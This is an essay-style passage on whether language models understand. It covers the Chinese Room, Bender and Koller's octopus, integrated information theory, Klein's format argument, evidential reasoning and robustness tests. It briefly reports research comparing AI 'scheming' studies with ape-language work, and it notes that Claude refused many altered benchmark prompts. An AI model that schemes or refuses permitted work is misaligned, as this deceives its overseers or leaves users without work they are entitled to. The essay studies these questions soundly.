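Searle objects that the systems reply is circular. The only reason to believe in a second mind, he argues, is that the program produces the right answers, and the dispute is over whether right answers are enough to show understanding. He adds that if an input, an output and a program in between were sufficient, even a stomach would understand, because one can describe digestion as information processing.

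Searle is right that the systems reply doesn't show that the room understands. But he claims to have shown that no program is ever sufficient for understanding, so he has to show that if the man doesn't understand, nothing else in the setup does either. Having the man memorise the rules moves the process into his head but doesn't show this. The stomach is a poor comparison for functional understanding, which requires good answers and an internal model of the subject, because a stomach has neither.

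Critics who say we picture far too simple a program are right about the scale of the task. Producing one token with the largest version of Llama 2 takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its 70 billion weights. Searle would need more than 4,000 years to do this at one operation a second without sleep.

Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle's Chinese Room argument to waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no light, and concluding that the electromagnetic theory of light is false. The moving magnet does make electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is far too low to see. The Churchlands agree that the Chinese Room doesn't understand, but they think a system might understand if it transforms vectors, as they believe the brain does. Searle can reply that a person could do the vector arithmetic by hand too.

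### Robots, water pipes and artificial neurons

Supporters of the robot reply accept that a computer in a room wouldn't understand Chinese. They suggest giving it a body with a camera and arms, so that it can connect the word for hamburger with hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining the room, with himself in it, inside the robot's head. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the arms, but to him they are all meaningless shapes. He adds that the reply gives up strong AI, because it makes understanding depend on causal connections with the world as well as on a program.

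Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that Searle was right that running a program isn't enough for understanding, but wrong to rule out understanding in a robot connected to the world. In Searle's example, a man inside the robot's head links its camera to its arm. This is an unusual link, and its failure to produce understanding doesn't show that every link would fail. Fodor admitted that we don't know which links would work, and he later distanced himself from this version of the reply. The point still seems correct, though it leaves open whether any robot understands.

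Other critics proposed a program that simulates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. In reply, Searle replaces the computer with a system of water pipes that has a connection for each synapse, and a man who opens and closes the valves as the program directs. He thinks it is absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his argument no longer rests only on his own inability to understand Chinese, but also on the intuition behind Leibniz's mill, that waterworks don't understand.

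That intuition is weaker if the change is gradual. Suppose a man's neurons fail one at a time, and surgeons replace each with an artificial neuron that Searle controls by radio. If each replacement does exactly what the old neuron did, the man will go on talking as before. On Searle's view, he might eventually stop meaning anything by his words, but it is hard to say when or why this would happen.

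Even if Searle is right about all these cases, his argument does little to rule out functional understanding. He stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and the rules could include any internal model that a program can have. He would call this understanding only in the metaphorical sense in which an automatic door "knows" when to open. In a 2010 summary he said that a program isn't sufficient for consciousness or for intentionality, the property of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his original argument doesn't directly support this shift to consciousness. Someone who separates understanding from consciousness could say that a program creates the first without the second.

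### Bender and Koller on form and meaning

Even people who think a program could understand may doubt that it could learn to from text alone. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that defines its symbols only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads to more unfamiliar words, and nothing connects any of them to the world.

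In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller turned this worry into an argument about language models. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, quotes their definition of a language model as a system "trained only on the task of string prediction". They use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is the relation between forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. One can write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention that someone can use it to convey. Their argument is then:

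1. To learn meaning, a system must learn which expressions go with which intentions.
2. Text contains the expressions but not the intentions.
3. A system can't learn the pairs from only one side of them.
4. So a system that learns only from text can't learn meaning.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes their best-known example. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages without ever seeing the things they are about. It then starts impersonating one of the islanders. It does well at small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fighting off a bear, it has no useful advice.

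This ending is less persuasive than it was in 2020, because current models can give sensible advice about bears. They learned from the great deal people have written on the subject, whereas the octopus had only two islanders' messages. But Bender and Koller's conclusion doesn't depend on the octopus giving bad answers. By their definition, an octopus that had read everything ever written about bears and gave perfect advice would still have only one side of each pair.

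Their third premise is the most doubtful, because one side of a relation can contain a lot of information about the other. The Othello network, for example, could recover the board from lists of moves because the board determines which moves are legal. Text also contains patterns that come from what its writers were describing. Bender and Koller could answer that the network has recovered a structure without learning that it belongs to a game with discs and players. How serious this gap is depends on what meaning requires.

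### Replies from concepts, communities and cameras

Researchers disagree about whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, about half agreed that it could.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) defend the view that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. Nobody has seen justice or a prime number, and we learn what these words mean mainly through their connections with other words. Text is full of such connections. On this view, meaning doesn't always need a link to something outside language, so the lack of such a link doesn't by itself rule out understanding in a system trained only on text.

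Two experiments described in *Agentic Large Language Models* support, to some extent, the view that models can learn how colours and directions relate to each other from text alone. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that text-only models arrange colour words in a pattern similar to how people perceive colours. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north" in a small grid world written as text. The model could then use direction words that weren't in the examples. It could still do so when the researchers rotated the grid world, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction.

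The rotated grid suggests that text alone may provide much of the structure of meaning but leave out some of the connections between that structure and a particular world. GPT-3 had learned from text how the directions relate to one another, for instance that north is opposite south, but it needed a few examples to determine which way was north.

If meaning depends on relations between concepts, a model has to get those relations right. But many models that learned in training that A is B failed to infer that B is A. For example, they could name a celebrity's parent but couldn't name the celebrity when given the parent. They didn't have this problem when the information was in the prompt, so they could handle the relation but had stored the fact in only one direction.

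A model's accuracy can also depend too much on how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely one. More recent reasoning models do much better, but the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) offer a different defense of text, arguing that a model may inherit what its words refer to. Many people know the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of some axioms that Richard Dedekind had found first. They still refer to Peano when they use his name, because they got it from others who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a model trained on a community's writing may acquire reference in much the same way. But if speakers must also intend to use a name as others do, a critic can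 ask whether a model has any such intention.

By contrast, people who appeal to images and actions concede, at least for the sake of argument, that text alone may be too little, but they point out that many models now learn from more than text. Some models process pictures and sound, and agents can act on a computer and observe the results. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets some feedback on what "delete" means. Bender and Koller's argument, as they defined its target, doesn't cover systems trained in these ways.

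This is a modern version of the robot reply, and Searle would say that the network receives a picture as more numbers. The evidence for it is also weaker than one might expect. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models with vision have struggled with relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and that a 2026 study found that many of their problems persist. Agents still get most of their feedback as text, and that feedback changes the weights only if developers later train on it. Nobody seems to have tested whether acting in the world improves a model's internal representations of what words mean.

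### Feedback and the unfolding argument

Searle thought that the physical causes inside a brain matter, but he didn't say exactly which ones. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, gives a precise answer for consciousness. Roughly, according to the theory, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. The measure of this is called Φ (phi). To calculate it, one finds the way of cutting the system in two that changes these effects least, and measures how much they change.

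In a purely feedforward system, later parts never affect earlier ones, so the system can always be divided into two parts with influence running only from one to the other. Its Φ is therefore zero, and according to integrated information theory it has no conscious experience, however clever its behaviour.

A single forward pass looks like such a system, because no signal goes back from a higher layer to a lower one. But the transformer architecture is not enough to conclude that the theory rules out consciousness, because the autoregressive loop returns each chosen token to the input, and the theory applies to physical parts, not to software architecture. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch have argued that ordinary digital computers would have almost no consciousness even if they simulated a human brain. Their argument, like Searle's, would apply to any program on those machines.

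In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues published an objection called the unfolding argument. A network with feedback is called recurrent, and one without feedback is called feedforward. For any limited period, a recurrent network has a feedforward equivalent that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The machine that keeps a running total, for example, sends each result back to a single adder. Three adders in a row, each passing its result to the next, could give the same totals for three inputs. This design has no feedback, but it needs an extra adder for every extra input.

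Doerig and colleagues then argue as follows:

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness by relying on what people report or otherwise do.
2. For any recurrent system, a feedforward system could give the same reports and behave in the same way.
3. So these tests can't show that feedback makes the difference between being conscious and not being conscious.

"The Unfolding Argument" concludes that a theory which makes consciousness depend on feedback is either false or scientifically untestable. An unfolded copy of a person's brain, which has no feedback connections, would still report seeing red, but its Φ, the measure of consciousness in integrated information theory, would be zero.

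Defenders of integrated information theory reply that each of us also has direct knowledge of our own experience, and that the theory starts there. They then test the theory on humans, whose reports of their experience are usually trustworthy, before applying it to unfamiliar systems. The cerebellum, for example, contains most of the brain's neurons but has little of the feedback that the theory requires, and people with severe damage to it remain conscious. This is a reasonable way to support the theory, although other theories can also explain the example. But it doesn't give us a way to check whether the theory is right about a machine that behaves exactly like a conscious person.

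Both positions are compatible with functional understanding. The row of adders adds as well as the machine with feedback and produces the same intermediate totals, though in different places. If Tononi is right, a feedforward system could have an accurate internal model of chess and play brilliantly without experiencing anything.

### Klein's argument from the format of thought

In *What do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) presents an objection that depends on how transformers work. He calls the redescription fallacy "too cheap" and tries to avoid it by looking for a specific resource that human language requires and the architecture seems to exclude.

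The resource is a format, meaning the way a representation is organised regardless of what it represents. Klein identifies a format by what one can do with it and what stays the same afterwards. He distinguishes three broad families:

- **Sublinear formats**, such as sets, have no order.
- **Linear formats**, such as lists, put their items in a single order.
- **Supralinear formats**, such as trees and graphs, have more structure than a single order.

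Klein argues from research in cognitive science that human language processing needs supralinear formats, such as trees. In "The dogs that chased the cat are tired", the verb "are" agrees with "dogs", although "cat" is closer. A tree can show this by grouping "that chased the cat" with "dogs", whereas a plain list shows only the order of the words. Noam Chomsky argued in the 1950s that models which treat a sentence as a chain of words can't capture its grammar.

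Klein then examines the residual stream, the collection of token vectors that each layer reads and updates. If engineers did not add position information to these vectors or use a mask, rearranging the input tokens would only rearrange the outputs in the same way. The basic operations therefore treat the vectors as an unordered collection.

Most language models also have a mask, which prevents a token's vector from taking in information about later tokens. What a transformer T does with the first n tokens of an input X is then the same, or very nearly the same, whether or not more tokens follow:

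T(X[n]) ≈ T(X)[n]

Here [n] means "the first n positions". Klein calls this property substring invariance. The mask gives the tokens a definite order, so the format is at least linear, but Klein thinks substring invariance makes a richer format unlikely.

Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod", where "fish" is a verb, with "To fish, you are a giant", where it is a noun. A person who reaches the end of either sentence can go back and work out which meaning "fish" has. In a masked transformer, the vectors for "To fish" are the same in both sentences, and no later word can change them. Klein concludes that such a transformer doesn't process language as people do. He extends this conclusion more tentatively to transformers without a mask, because they otherwise work in much the same way.

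This argument is a better model for critics than "it's just a function" because someone could accept that a network computes a function and still reject the objection. Another architecture might give similar outputs using trees, and Klein's reasoning would not apply to it. Each premise can also be tested against evidence. For example, if transformers do so much with lists, perhaps people use lists too. Klein considers this and rejects it, partly because he finds the evidence against it from cognitive science too strong.

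He admits that his argument isn't "entirely knockdown", because a later position could hold a description of the whole tree up to that point. The vector for "rod", for example, could record that "fish" was a verb. He sees no obvious way for a transformer to do this, because every position would have to support arbitrarily complex structures. He also limits his discussion to very simple models and takes his examples from OpenAI's first GPT, from 2018. In a note dated 26 August 2025, he wrote that he wasn't entirely happy with the draft but stood by the general argument.

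The Othello network suggests that a later position can do more than Klein expects. Although the network has a mask, probes can recover the whole board, a two-dimensional array that Klein counts as supralinear, from the vector at a single position in the list of moves. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning found something similar for grammar in BERT, a Google model without a mask. A simple transformation of BERT's word vectors made the distances between them approximate the distances between words in a grammatical tree.

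Klein can reply that a network may contain information about a tree without using it as a tree, just as a photograph of a graph isn't a data structure that a program can search. This distinction is sound but hard to apply to the Othello network, which uses its record of the board to predict moves. A model with a chain of thought could also read a whole sentence, write out its structure, and use what it wrote in later passes. Klein's argument therefore seems weaker for current models than for the ones he studied.

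He suggests that transformers instead imitate a simple machine that could have produced their training text, and work out many of that machine's states in parallel. On this view, people and models have learned to use the same language by different means, much as butterflies and hummingbirds separately evolved long tongues to reach nectar. He accepts that models can produce text without understanding, but adds that people often do so without deep understanding too.

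### What a critic of functional understanding would still need

To count against functional understanding, each argument would need a further claim about what a system can do or how accurate its internal models can be:

| Argument | What the system supposedly lacks | What a critic would still have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Leibniz's mill | Anything that explains perception | No arrangement of mechanical parts can form an accurate internal model |
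| Chinese Room | Meaning that goes beyond formal rules | No program can have an accurate internal model that guides good answers |
| Form and meaning | A link between words and the world | Text contains too little information to build an accurate model of the subject |
| Integrated information theory | Feedback among physical parts | Some necessary ability or internal model is impossible without feedback |
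| Format of thought | A format richer than a list | List-like processing can't support accurate and general internal models |

The first two of these further claims are hard to believe. The network that learned modular addition has an accurate method for its task that a person could carry out with pencil and paper. Rapaport goes further, arguing that there is no generally accepted proof that any essential aspect of cognition, except possibly conscious experience, is beyond computation. The lack of such a proof doesn't show that programs can do everything minds can, but it does mean that critics can't treat a limit on computation as established.

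The claim about feedback fails for any task that a system can complete in a limited time, because the unfolded version would complete it too. Feedback may still matter in practice, since the unfolded version can need far more hardware.

The claim that text alone cannot produce understanding is more plausible for some subjects than for others. Grzankowski and colleagues classify Bender and Koller as deflationists about semantic understanding in particular. A network can master addition modulo 113 without connecting its symbols to the physical world, but a model that has only read about left and right may have no way to tell which is which in a photograph. A critic would have to show, for each subject, what text leaves out and whether images or actions can supply it.

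Klein's argument leads to the most specific predictions. He expects transformers to have trouble reversing strings and doing tasks that lack the parallel shortcuts he thinks they rely on. The shell game with five cups is one of those tasks, but a model can avoid the difficulty by using a chain of thought. To use the argument against functional understanding, a critic would need to find a comparable limit on understanding sentences and show that it remains when the model can write and reread its own notes.

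## Who has to prove what

A critic who can't find such a limit may still say nobody has shown that any language model understands. Defenders often answer that nobody has shown the opposite. Both can be right, because they are often defending different claims that need different kinds of support.

### Three claims and what each one needs

"No system of this kind could understand" is a claim about every transformer, including ones nobody has built. A list of failures can't establish it, because a better-trained model might succeed. The claim needs an argument that the architecture rules out understanding, much as the TC0 result limits what any single forward pass can do, whatever the weights. Grzankowski and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who says that a model's training or mechanism excludes mental states. They add that the science of the mind is too young for confident claims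 about what most mental states require.

"This system understands" is a claim about one trained model and, usually, one subject. It needs positive evidence, such as good answers to new questions or a mechanism that researchers have traced. Lin advises evaluators to specify the prompts, tools and surrounding software that a model used to show an ability, because the same model may succeed in one setting and fail in another.

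People who say "we don't know" whether neural networks understand don't have to prove that understanding is impossible or demonstrate that it occurs. Hussain and colleagues take this position on machine cognition, writing that "the jury is still out". But people who say they don't know should be able to say what would change their minds. If they would dismiss every possible test result and every possible mechanism, they are claiming that understanding is impossible without arguing for it. Conscious grasp is a partial exception, because someone can reasonably say that nobody yet knows what would count as evidence of it.

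People usually state the "just a function" objection as the first claim, but they offer only enough support for the third.

### Where to start when the evidence is thin

In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it, a rule now called Morgan's Canon. The usual simple explanations in animal psychology are reflexes, inborn responses to particular triggers, and basic learning from rewards. Millière and Buckner apply a version of Morgan's Canon to language models by taking a Blockhead-style lookup table as their null hypothesis, the explanation that researchers should try to refute. They don't believe that language models are lookup tables, but they want evidence that rules this out.

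Assuming the simplest explanation by default, starting with a lookup table, gives researchers a rival to understanding that makes testable predictions. This default is biased towards denying understanding if researchers keep the simple explanation whenever it is barely possible, even when another explains the evidence better. It can also make understanding too easy to establish, because the lookup table is easy to refute. Researchers then have to test the next simplest explanation, such as shallow rules like ELIZA's.

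Grzankowski and colleagues instead recommend ascribing mental states to an apparently minded system unless there is a specific reason not to, which they call a defeater. One reason they give is Harnad's comparison with a pen-pal. They also argue that the ordinary use of words like "believe" is some evidence of what the words mean, so anyone whose theory departs from ordinary use has to justify the departure. Biologists, for example, corrected the popular idea that kelp is a plant, but that idea still helped to determine which group of organisms "plant" should name.

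This default guards against denying that something has a mind merely because it is a machine. Its weakness is that models learn from text written by people, so they would tend to sound as if they had minds whether or not they did. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that anyone who saw a mind in ELIZA was wrong, and they apply their default mainly to undemanding mental states such as beliefs.

Others demand strong evidence because people see minds in machines too readily, a tendency called the Eliza effect. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. In the best-known case, Herbert Terrace's team taught signs to a chimpanzee named Nim, but after studying the recordings Terrace concluded that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers. *Lessons from a Chimp* warns that AI researchers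 have motives to find what they look for. It also cautions against saying that a model "knows" it is being evaluated merely because it can distinguish tests from ordinary conversations. It does not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future systems.

A high bar can introduce the opposite bias, and it is fair only if people would have to meet it too. The primatologist Frans de Waal used the word "anthropodenial" for dismissing animals' abilities too readily, and *Agentic Large Language Models* applies the idea to machines. Hussain and colleagues note that people often prefer a human adviser to an algorithm that performs equally well or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", a related bias of judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability. For instance, a researcher might demand near-perfect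 grammar from a network while treating people's mistakes as slips.

The harm from a mistake can also justify caution. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a model's diagnoses should demand strong evidence that the model is competent. A company worried that criminals will use a model to break into its computers should act on much weaker evidence. But these are reasons for acting, and they don't affect how likely the model is to have the ability. On that question, *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober's remark that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". With enough good evidence, people who start from different defaults should reach similar conclusions.

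### Why being a function is not evidence

Evidence can bring people together only if it is more likely on one hypothesis than on the other. Suppose we want to know whether a model understands school arithmetic problems, in the sense of having a reliable method for them, and we start at 50%. The other possibility is that it relies on superficial cues. The probabilities for passing and failing below are invented for illustration:

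| Observation | Probability if it understands | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability of understanding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It computes a function | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| It passes a test with reworded problems | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| It fails that test | 10% | 70% | 1/7 | 12.5% |

Every transformer computes a function whether or not it understands, so learning this shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the probability that a model understands. Someone who starts at 90% should stay there. Failing the test is seven times as likely if the model doesn't understand, so a failure should lower an estimate of 50% to 12.5%.

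A critic might say that the first row begs the question, because if no function can understand, a system that understands would never be a function. But this critic gives every transformer a zero probability of understanding from the start, and no observation could raise it. That assumption restates the objection's second premise, which still needs an argument.

### Most functions do not understand

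A better reply is that the starting figure of 50% is far too high. A function picked at random from all possible functions would almost certainly understand nothing, so perhaps we should start with a tiny probability for a transformer too.

The claim about random functions is true. Almost all functions produce gibberish. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a function with randomly chosen outputs has about 1 chance in 10⁴⁷ of giving one particular correct token for each of ten prompts. But random functions are a poor comparison for a trained model, because we already know that the model doesn't produce gibberish. Training searches for functions that predict text well among those that a limited number of weights can represent. We need to know how many of the functions that meet both conditions understand, and counting all possible functions doesn't tell us. Most ways of arranging the atoms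 in a human body wouldn't produce understanding either, but that is no reason to doubt that our neighbours understand us.

A critic can defend a low starting probability that a neural network understands by arguing, for example, that earlier machines did not understand or that training often rewards shortcuts. These are reasonable considerations, but they don't depend on the network being a function.

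Good evidence can also overcome a low starting probability. At 1%, the odds are 1:99. If the model passes five tests like the one in the table, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds are multiplied by 3⁵, or 243, and become 243:99, a probability of about 71%. This assumes the tests are independent, since five rewordings of the same question would count for little more than one test.

### Changing the question slightly

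Researchers call a test of this kind a robustness test. Grzankowski and colleagues set out the reasoning behind it:

1. If a model has some ability, it should do well across all the tasks for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

They compare this to a tutor whose pupil does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor would suspect the pupil had cheated or memorised the answers to reused questions.

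In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a well-known test of this kind on 25 models. They turned 100 published school arithmetic problems into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. In one problem, Sophie has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. She has 62 toys in all, so 14 of them are balls. Another version might have a different child and different numbers, but the method would be the same.

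Some models did worse on the new versions. Google's small Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79.1%, which suggests it had benefited from seeing the published problems or very similar ones. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, scored 95% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions.

The researchers then added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. BGR's *This Apple AI Study Suggests ChatGPT And Other Chatbots Can't Actually Reason* describes a problem about counting kiwis, which mentions that some were smaller than average. Models subtracted the small ones. Scores fell by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's score fell to 63%. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

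*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 forum post, challenges that interpretation. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the problems with extra clauses, so the post used new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. On 945 of these problems, GPT-4o's score dropped by almost as much as in the original study. But many of the clauses were ambiguous. One basketball problem added that three baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which a sensible reader might take into account. GPT-5.5 checked the clauses and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. On those, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, and none of the losses was statistically distinguishable from zero.

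The rerun includes GPT-4o, so the result can't be due only to newer models being better. The result suggests that many of the original failures may have been reasonable responses to unclear questions. If a model that understood arithmetic would fail such a question half the time, and one that didn't would fail 70% of the time, a failure would lower the probability that the model understands arithmetic only from 50% to about 42%.

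However, the rerun is not conclusive. The new clauses may differ from Apple's, and 117 problems are too few to exclude a small effect. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the problems when used as a checker and a second model kept 36%, although the losses were statistically indistinguishable from zero with either selection. A language model used as a checker may also keep the clauses that language models easily ignore and discard the ones that confuse them.

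In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested four models on 4,473 variations of 100 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 98% of the original problems. It scored about 97% on reworded problems and on problems with irrelevant sentences added, after weighting for how much the text had changed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was also stable on these variations, but GPT-4o mini fell from 89% to 68% when irrelevant sentences were added.

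Other variations made the problem impossible to answer. When essential information was missing, the models noticed 92% to 95% of the time. But when the problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini noticed only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise usually calculated an answer. This is better evidence of a real weakness than the kiwi problem, because someone who follows what a problem describes should often notice that it can't happen. The instructions asked for a final number, which may have discouraged objections, but the models still objected to missing information under the same instructions. None of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026, and the strongest may not share this weakness.

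Tests on harder mathematics give mixed results. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes of text and format to problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. The leading models mostly kept their accuracy, but models with openly available weights lost up to 54% of theirs on average. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 70% to 20% on a competition problem when experts rewrote it without changing the answer, but this is a single problem chosen as an example.

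Passing a robustness test can mislead too. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tests Claude Haiku 4.5 on the GSM-Symbolic problems and warns that they were public before the model's training ended. A model might do well because it has already seen the variations. Researchers can write new problems, but they have to decide how different a problem must be to count as new. Changing only the names may not be enough, and changing too much may test a different ability.

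### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A pupil who cheats may perform well without competence, and a nervous pupil who knows the subject may perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers usually apply this distinction to language models in only one direction, being suspicious of good performance but treating bad performance as proof that the ability is missing.

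A model may fail a test because the test also requires a skill other than the one being measured. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models which was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed better grammar than the answers did, because answering a question about grammar is a separate task from using grammar. Similarly, a model that miscounts the letter r in "strawberry" may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as single letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with perception rather than with thought.

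A model may also fail because it has too little computation available. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat some of its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars: "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Its weights were the same throughout, so the early mistake didn't show that it couldn't solve the problem.

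A third possibility is that another mechanism interferes. In the network that learned addition modulo 113, memorised answers hid the general method for thousands of training passes.

Unequal test conditions can distort comparisons between language models and people. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

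These explanations could become excuses for any failure. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched average people on letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, and the models did much worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without extra tools. But people also have to keep track of positions in the scrambled alphabet, so doing so is arguably part of the ability the puzzles test.

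Researchers can settle such a dispute by removing the suspected obstacle and testing the model again, for example by giving it a tool for counting. If its score recovers, the obstacle explains the failure. If not, the defender has to find another explanation or accept that the ability is probably missing.

The same question arises with very long puzzles. In 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that accuracy collapsed as the puzzles became more complex, but that a critic, Lawsen, thought parts of the design might have lowered the scores unfairly. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767. A person who understood the method perfectly might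 also make a mistake writing out so many moves. Asking for a short program that produces the moves would better test whether a model knows the method.

In the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Claude refused many of the altered prompts. These refusals are failures to do the task and a practical problem for users, but they show very little about whether Claude could have solved the problems.

### Limits that people predicted

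Some critics predict from a network's design that it will never do certain things. These predictions are useful because later systems can prove them wrong. The best-known one is about the perceptron, the artificial neuron that outputs 1 only if its total is above zero.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such devices can't compute. The simplest example is XOR. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a bias b, one perceptron would need:

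- b ≤ 0, so that the output is 0 when both inputs are 0
- w₁ + b > 0, so that the output is 1 when only the first input is 1
- w₂ + b > 0, so that the output is 1 when only the second input is 1
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, so that the output is 0 when both inputs are 1

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights will work. Minsky and Papert proved a more general result for perceptrons that first pass an image through fixed detectors. Such a perceptron can tell whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one of its detectors examines every point.

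These theorems are still true, but they apply to a single layer of adjustable weights. A few perceptrons in successive layers can compute XOR, as four of the NAND gates in the half adder do. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers added power, but their "intuitive judgment" was that extending the approach to many layers would be "sterile". They presented this as a question for research, yet many readers took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks with several layers could learn XOR and similar tasks with backpropagation, a method developers still use to train transformers.

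Enthusiasts have made bad predictions too. In 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. The record is a reason to distrust confident predictions from both sides and to check exactly which systems a theorem covers.

A more recent argument is that errors compound in the autoregressive loop. If each step of a solution is right with probability p, and mistakes are independent and permanent, the chance of getting n steps right is pⁿ. If p is 99%, the chance of getting 500 steps right is less than 1%. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite this exponential decline as a sign of language models' "inherent unreliability" in complex reasoning.

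The arithmetic is correct, but the architecture doesn't determine p, the chance of getting each step right. If p rises to 99.99%, the chance of completing 500 steps without a mistake is about 95%. A model with a chain of thought can also check its work and correct mistakes. The argument explains why long problems are hard for an unreliable model, but it doesn't set a limit for all language models.

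FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how quickly such a limit can move. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

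The first score is for the test's original 50 problems, and the second is for a revised set of 43. Epoch AI published the revised set in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the early failures may therefore have been due to faulty problems. But if Tier 4 had about the same share of faulty problems as FrontierMath as a whole, they could explain less than half of the rise.

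Astra's score refutes any claim that no language model can solve such problems, regardless of how Astra solves them. It doesn't refute Mirzadeh and colleagues, who wrote only about the models of their time. But it does count against treating their finding as a permanent limit on systems that write one token at a time, assuming that Astra is still such a system.

Whether Astra understands the mathematics depends on what understanding requires. If reliable performance on unfamiliar problems is enough, the score is strong evidence that it does, provided that the problems or close variants weren't in its training data. If understanding requires an accurate internal model, the score is good evidence that Astra isn't just using a lookup table or a few shallow rules, but researchers would still have to examine the network to find out what method it uses. If understanding requires a conscious grasp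 of the mathematics, the score may be little evidence either way, because nobody knows whether a system without experience would score any lower.

A critic who predicted that a lack of understanding would keep language models from solving research-level problems made a testable claim that turned out to be wrong. A critic who now says that Astra solves them without understanding may be right, but should say what Astra would do differently, or what researchers would find inside it, if it did understand.
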